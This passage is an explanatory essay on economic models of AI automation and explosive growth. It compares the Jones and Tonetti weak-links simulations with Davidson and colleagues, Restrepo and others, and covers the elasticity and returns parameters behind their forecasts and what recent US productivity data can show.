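To set up the simulations, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. No official statistics record this, so they used the AI tool Deep Research. It listed about 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one between 1920 and 2020. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

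These estimates have obvious weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti's published instructions for the car industry required every task to exist both in 1950 and today, which leaves out work that has disappeared or is new. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the answers vary.

How much growth automation explains depends on what counts as automation. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 a day, and the daily cost of a machine that can do it falls by 5% a year. The firm switches when the machine also costs $100 a day, so it saves nothing at first. Ten years later, the machine costs about $60 a day. Automation contributed nothing to growth if only the switch counts, but a great deal if the later savings count too.

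The estimate given earlier, that US business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth without further automation after 1950, includes the later savings. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the loss rises to 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

That result is hard to believe because it implies that productivity, apart from gains from better machines, has shrunk by at least 0.9% a year since 1950, as people got worse at their tasks or firms used their resources less well. Either σ between tasks is below 0.5, or Deep Research overestimated how fast machines took over tasks. If automation had gone half as fast, productivity apart from those gains could have grown by up to 1.1% a year.

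The calculation also assumes that firms first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as solving complex equations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast without new uses. But companies would have redirected their research, perhaps towards helping people with the tasks they still did, so the true loss could have been smaller.

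### Two simulations

The simulations add research to the model. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

In the simulation based on past patterns, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti write that income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth, but growth that rises this slowly would not produce that gain until around 2075.

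The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times what 2% growth would have produced. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

This fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate. Its dates therefore depend on machines throughout the economy already improving like computers by 2020. If this improvement begins later, the growth explosion also comes later.

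The numbers have changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used σ = 0.5. Their draft from the same month found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. In February, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The results above come from the March draft, which uses σ = 0.3.

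In May, Jones showed growth of 2.6% in the simulation based on past patterns, up from 2.5%, and 13% in the other simulation, up from just under 10% in the March draft. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post by Bayesian Investor, discusses a later draft with 13% growth by 2040 and a σ of 0.2.

Jones's summer 2026 journal article also seems to use σ = 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from the article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The ceiling formula gives 19% at σ = 0.2, but 35% at σ = 0.3. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other assumptions behind the fast simulation must also have changed.

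Within half a year, the preferred σ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and the fast forecast for 2040 rose by about a third. The numbers have all changed more than the general pattern, in which growth speeds up gradually and the paths diverge late.

### Why an explosion can be slow

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi, distinct from φ). If total output rises by 1%, so does research spending. The extra research produces ideas that improve machines, which eventually raises output per person by Φ%. The threshold for explosive growth is 1, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

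In the simulation based on past patterns, Φ is about 0.95. If the population grows by 1%, output at first grows by 1%. The additional research then raises output per person by 0.95%, which pays for more research and adds another 0.90%, and so on. All the rounds together add up to 19%. With the population growing by 1% a year, output per person therefore ends up growing by 19% a year, according to the formula

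long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

So even the cautious simulation leads to growth almost ten times as fast as today's, though getting there takes a very long time because each round of research and investment takes years. This growth also depends on a growing population. If the population grew by half a per cent a year, the formula would give long-run growth of 9.5%, and if the population stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero.

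A rough version of Φ uses quantities that economists can measure or estimate:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For past patterns, this gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1. With σ at 0.5 the result is 1.3, and with σ at 0.2 it is 0.9. The evidence on σ is therefore too weak to show whether past patterns would lead to an explosion.

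In the fast simulation, Φ is about 2.06, so the growth rate rises as the economy grows. In the simplest equation of this kind, the time until output becomes infinite is

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

| Φ | Starting from 2% growth | Starting from 4.2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 years | 240 years |
| 1.5 | 100 years | 48 years |
| 2.06 | 47 years | 22 years |

An economy with Φ just above 1 would speed up so slowly that nobody alive today would see much difference. Even when Φ is 2.06, the full simulation takes about 40 years rather than 22, because the tasks people still do slow the early stages. Real output would also run into limits on land and energy before becoming infinite.

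Jones regards this as a delay, and he still believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that harm may not be delayed in the same way. He points out that when every link in a chain is essential, damaging just one can do great harm, so someone could misuse AI to attack the financial system long before AI had improved every other part of the economy.

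### Whether the past is a good guide

Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but object to using past data to set the model's parameters. Coey points out that the model relies on more than 40 years of data, while the most important evidence about AI comes from the last three to five. He also doubts that research will keep working as it has. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would raise φ, the effect of existing technology on further progress.

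Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, which means that ideas quickly become harder to find. If AI raised φ to −1.5 and nothing else changed, Φ in the past-patterns simulation would rise from 0.95 to 1.14. The simulation would then eventually lead to an explosion in growth rather than steady growth, but only in the distant future.

Coey's other new objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas. A better algorithm and a better tractor both add to it, so the model cannot show AI research speeding up on its own. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

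The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots as capable as a typical human worker to arrive around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's slower simulation, as the blogger reads it, puts those robots in the 2040s or later. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in timing.

The model supports that diagnosis. When labour's share of income is stable, income per person grows each year by roughly

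improvement in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3, growth of 30% requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate. The figure is 15% if σ is 0.5 and 24% if σ is 0.2. At any of these values, 30% growth therefore requires automation to speed up roughly tenfold. Bayesian Investor's own timetable, in which the human share of tasks falls from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, implies even faster automation, with machines taking over about a third of the remaining tasks each year.

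Work on a computer could plausibly break with the past. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much. In 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one set of research tasks in seven months. Bayesian Investor extends this kind of trend to physical work, reasoning that robots' software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing power.

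The evidence there is much weaker. Graduate students still have to step in at the A-Lab when a sample spills and the robots can't continue. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is only partly right, because if energy became the scarce input, σ would still determine how much the shortage reduced output. But investors can build power stations, whereas they cannot quickly produce more adult workers, so an energy shortage would be more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

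### Whether automating AI research is enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what Coey found missing. It treats software, chips and other technology as separate fields, and progress in each helps the others. Higher output also funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

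An earlier version, presented by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, shows where such a result comes from. The amount of AI labour equals the quality of software times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. With rounded numbers, growth explodes if

0.5 × general research + production + software research + 5 × chip research > 1

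where each term stands for the share of that work that AI does. The weights depend mainly on how much progress extra research brings. In the long run, 1% more research effort improves chips by about 5%, software by 0.8% to 1.3%, and TFP in the wider economy by only 0.32%.

Automating all software research gives exactly 1, which is borderline. Automating 5% of everything else adds 0.33, three quarters of it from chip research. With the lowest estimate for software, based on the chess program Stockfish, software research alone would be below 1, but the total would still be about 1.15.

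Jones and Tonetti use a value of about one third for all ideas, almost the same as the value Davidson and colleagues use for total factor productivity. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve at the pace of the whole economy or at the much faster pace of software and chips.

An important weakness of the simple condition is that it combines human and AI labour with σ at 1, so the tasks that people still do never impose a ceiling. By the same formula, AI could set off an explosion by doing just 14% of the work in every field. With σ below 1, no fixed share short of 100% would be enough. The 2026 paper does allow for bottlenecks, and even with them growth can explode if automation spreads fast enough.

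*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related criticism of the standard models of AI research. These models measure progress only as efficiency, so they cannot distinguish an AI that does its existing tasks with fewer resources from one that can do new tasks.

Six years is also a very short time for physical changes. A new version of a program can spread in days, but an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. If better chips require new factories, most of the six years would pass before the first factory produced any.

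*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, describes another way for automation to keep spreading. When a machine does a task, it produces data that make it better at that task and help to automate similar ones. Unlike machines, data do not wear out. Farboodi and co-authors prove that growth then explodes in finite time even if tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

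A finite time could still be very long, and data from one task help most with automating closely related ones. Records of programming may help automate accounting but are less likely to help automate lifting a patient out of bed. The proof is therefore evidence that strong complements need not hold growth down forever, but it is not evidence that explosive growth is near.

### Work that growth can do without

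In Jones and Tonetti's model, any task that machines can never do eventually holds back the whole economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops the assumption that every task is essential. It assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would slow, from supplementary work, which growth does not require.

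As computing power becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work even though AI could do it. Fortune (2026) explains that much of this work would not be worth automating, because computing power would be more valuable elsewhere, for instance in reducing threats to humanity's survival.

Output then becomes the sum of what computing power produces and what people produce. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and computing power produces 10, and computing power grows by 50% a year. After ten years, computing power produces about 577 units and people still produce 100. The economy is growing by about 43% a year, and the rate keeps getting closer to 50%. Labour's share of output has fallen from 91% to 15%. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

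Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, summarise the result as separating economic growth from human labour. Growth would then depend on how fast companies could add computing power, which in turn depends on chip factories, power stations and permits. Those inputs could limit the growth rate for a long time, but they would not impose a permanent ceiling as long as companies could keep adding more of them.

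Restrepo's result depends on which work is essential. Building data centres does not require kindergarten teachers or live concerts, so computing could keep growing without them. But if people want more teaching and care from other people as they get richer, they will spend much of their extra income on services that cannot grow quickly. Measured growth would then slow, as Baumol described, even while production of chips and robots was still accelerating.

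The table compares the main assumptions.

| Source | How tasks combine | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | All essential, σ = 0.3 | 1.7% of human tasks a year at first | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers | All essential, σ = 0.3 | About 4% a year at first | Nearly 10% by 2040; explosion around 2060 if machines can do every task |
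| Bayesian Investor | Human tasks no longer limit growth after about 2030 | Nearly all work that growth needs, by about 2030 | At least 30% growth by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Explosion survives bottlenecks if automation is fast enough | All software research and 5% of other work | Explosion within six years |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | Strong complements | More tasks as data accumulate | Explosion at an unspecified date |
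| Restrepo | Some essential, others not | All bottleneck work | Growth follows computing power |

The forecasts differ more in how fast machines take over tasks than in σ. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate that speed from history, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of one field, and Restrepo assumes machines will eventually be able to do everything. None of them can derive the speed from economics alone, because it depends on what AI and robots will be able to do.

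### What US productivity figures can show

Forecasts for the near future are easier to check. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7 points. TFP in US private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, so an increase of 0.7 points would be large, while one of less than 0.1 points would be barely noticeable.

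Early studies found that AI made individual workers more productive, but national statistics did not show a matching gain. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas now sees signs of productivity gains from AI in the national data, after a large upward revision to the US figures.

A revision of that size also shows how unreliable recent figures are, and productivity can rise for a year or two for reasons unrelated to AI. Even a real gain could be a one-time rise in the level of productivity as firms adopt new tools, rather than the start of an acceleration.

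Growth figures can still provide evidence against the fastest path. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person would already be growing by about 5% a year in 2026, which would be hard to miss. Their slow simulation is almost impossible to test, because the growth rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points a year, far less than the usual revisions to the data.
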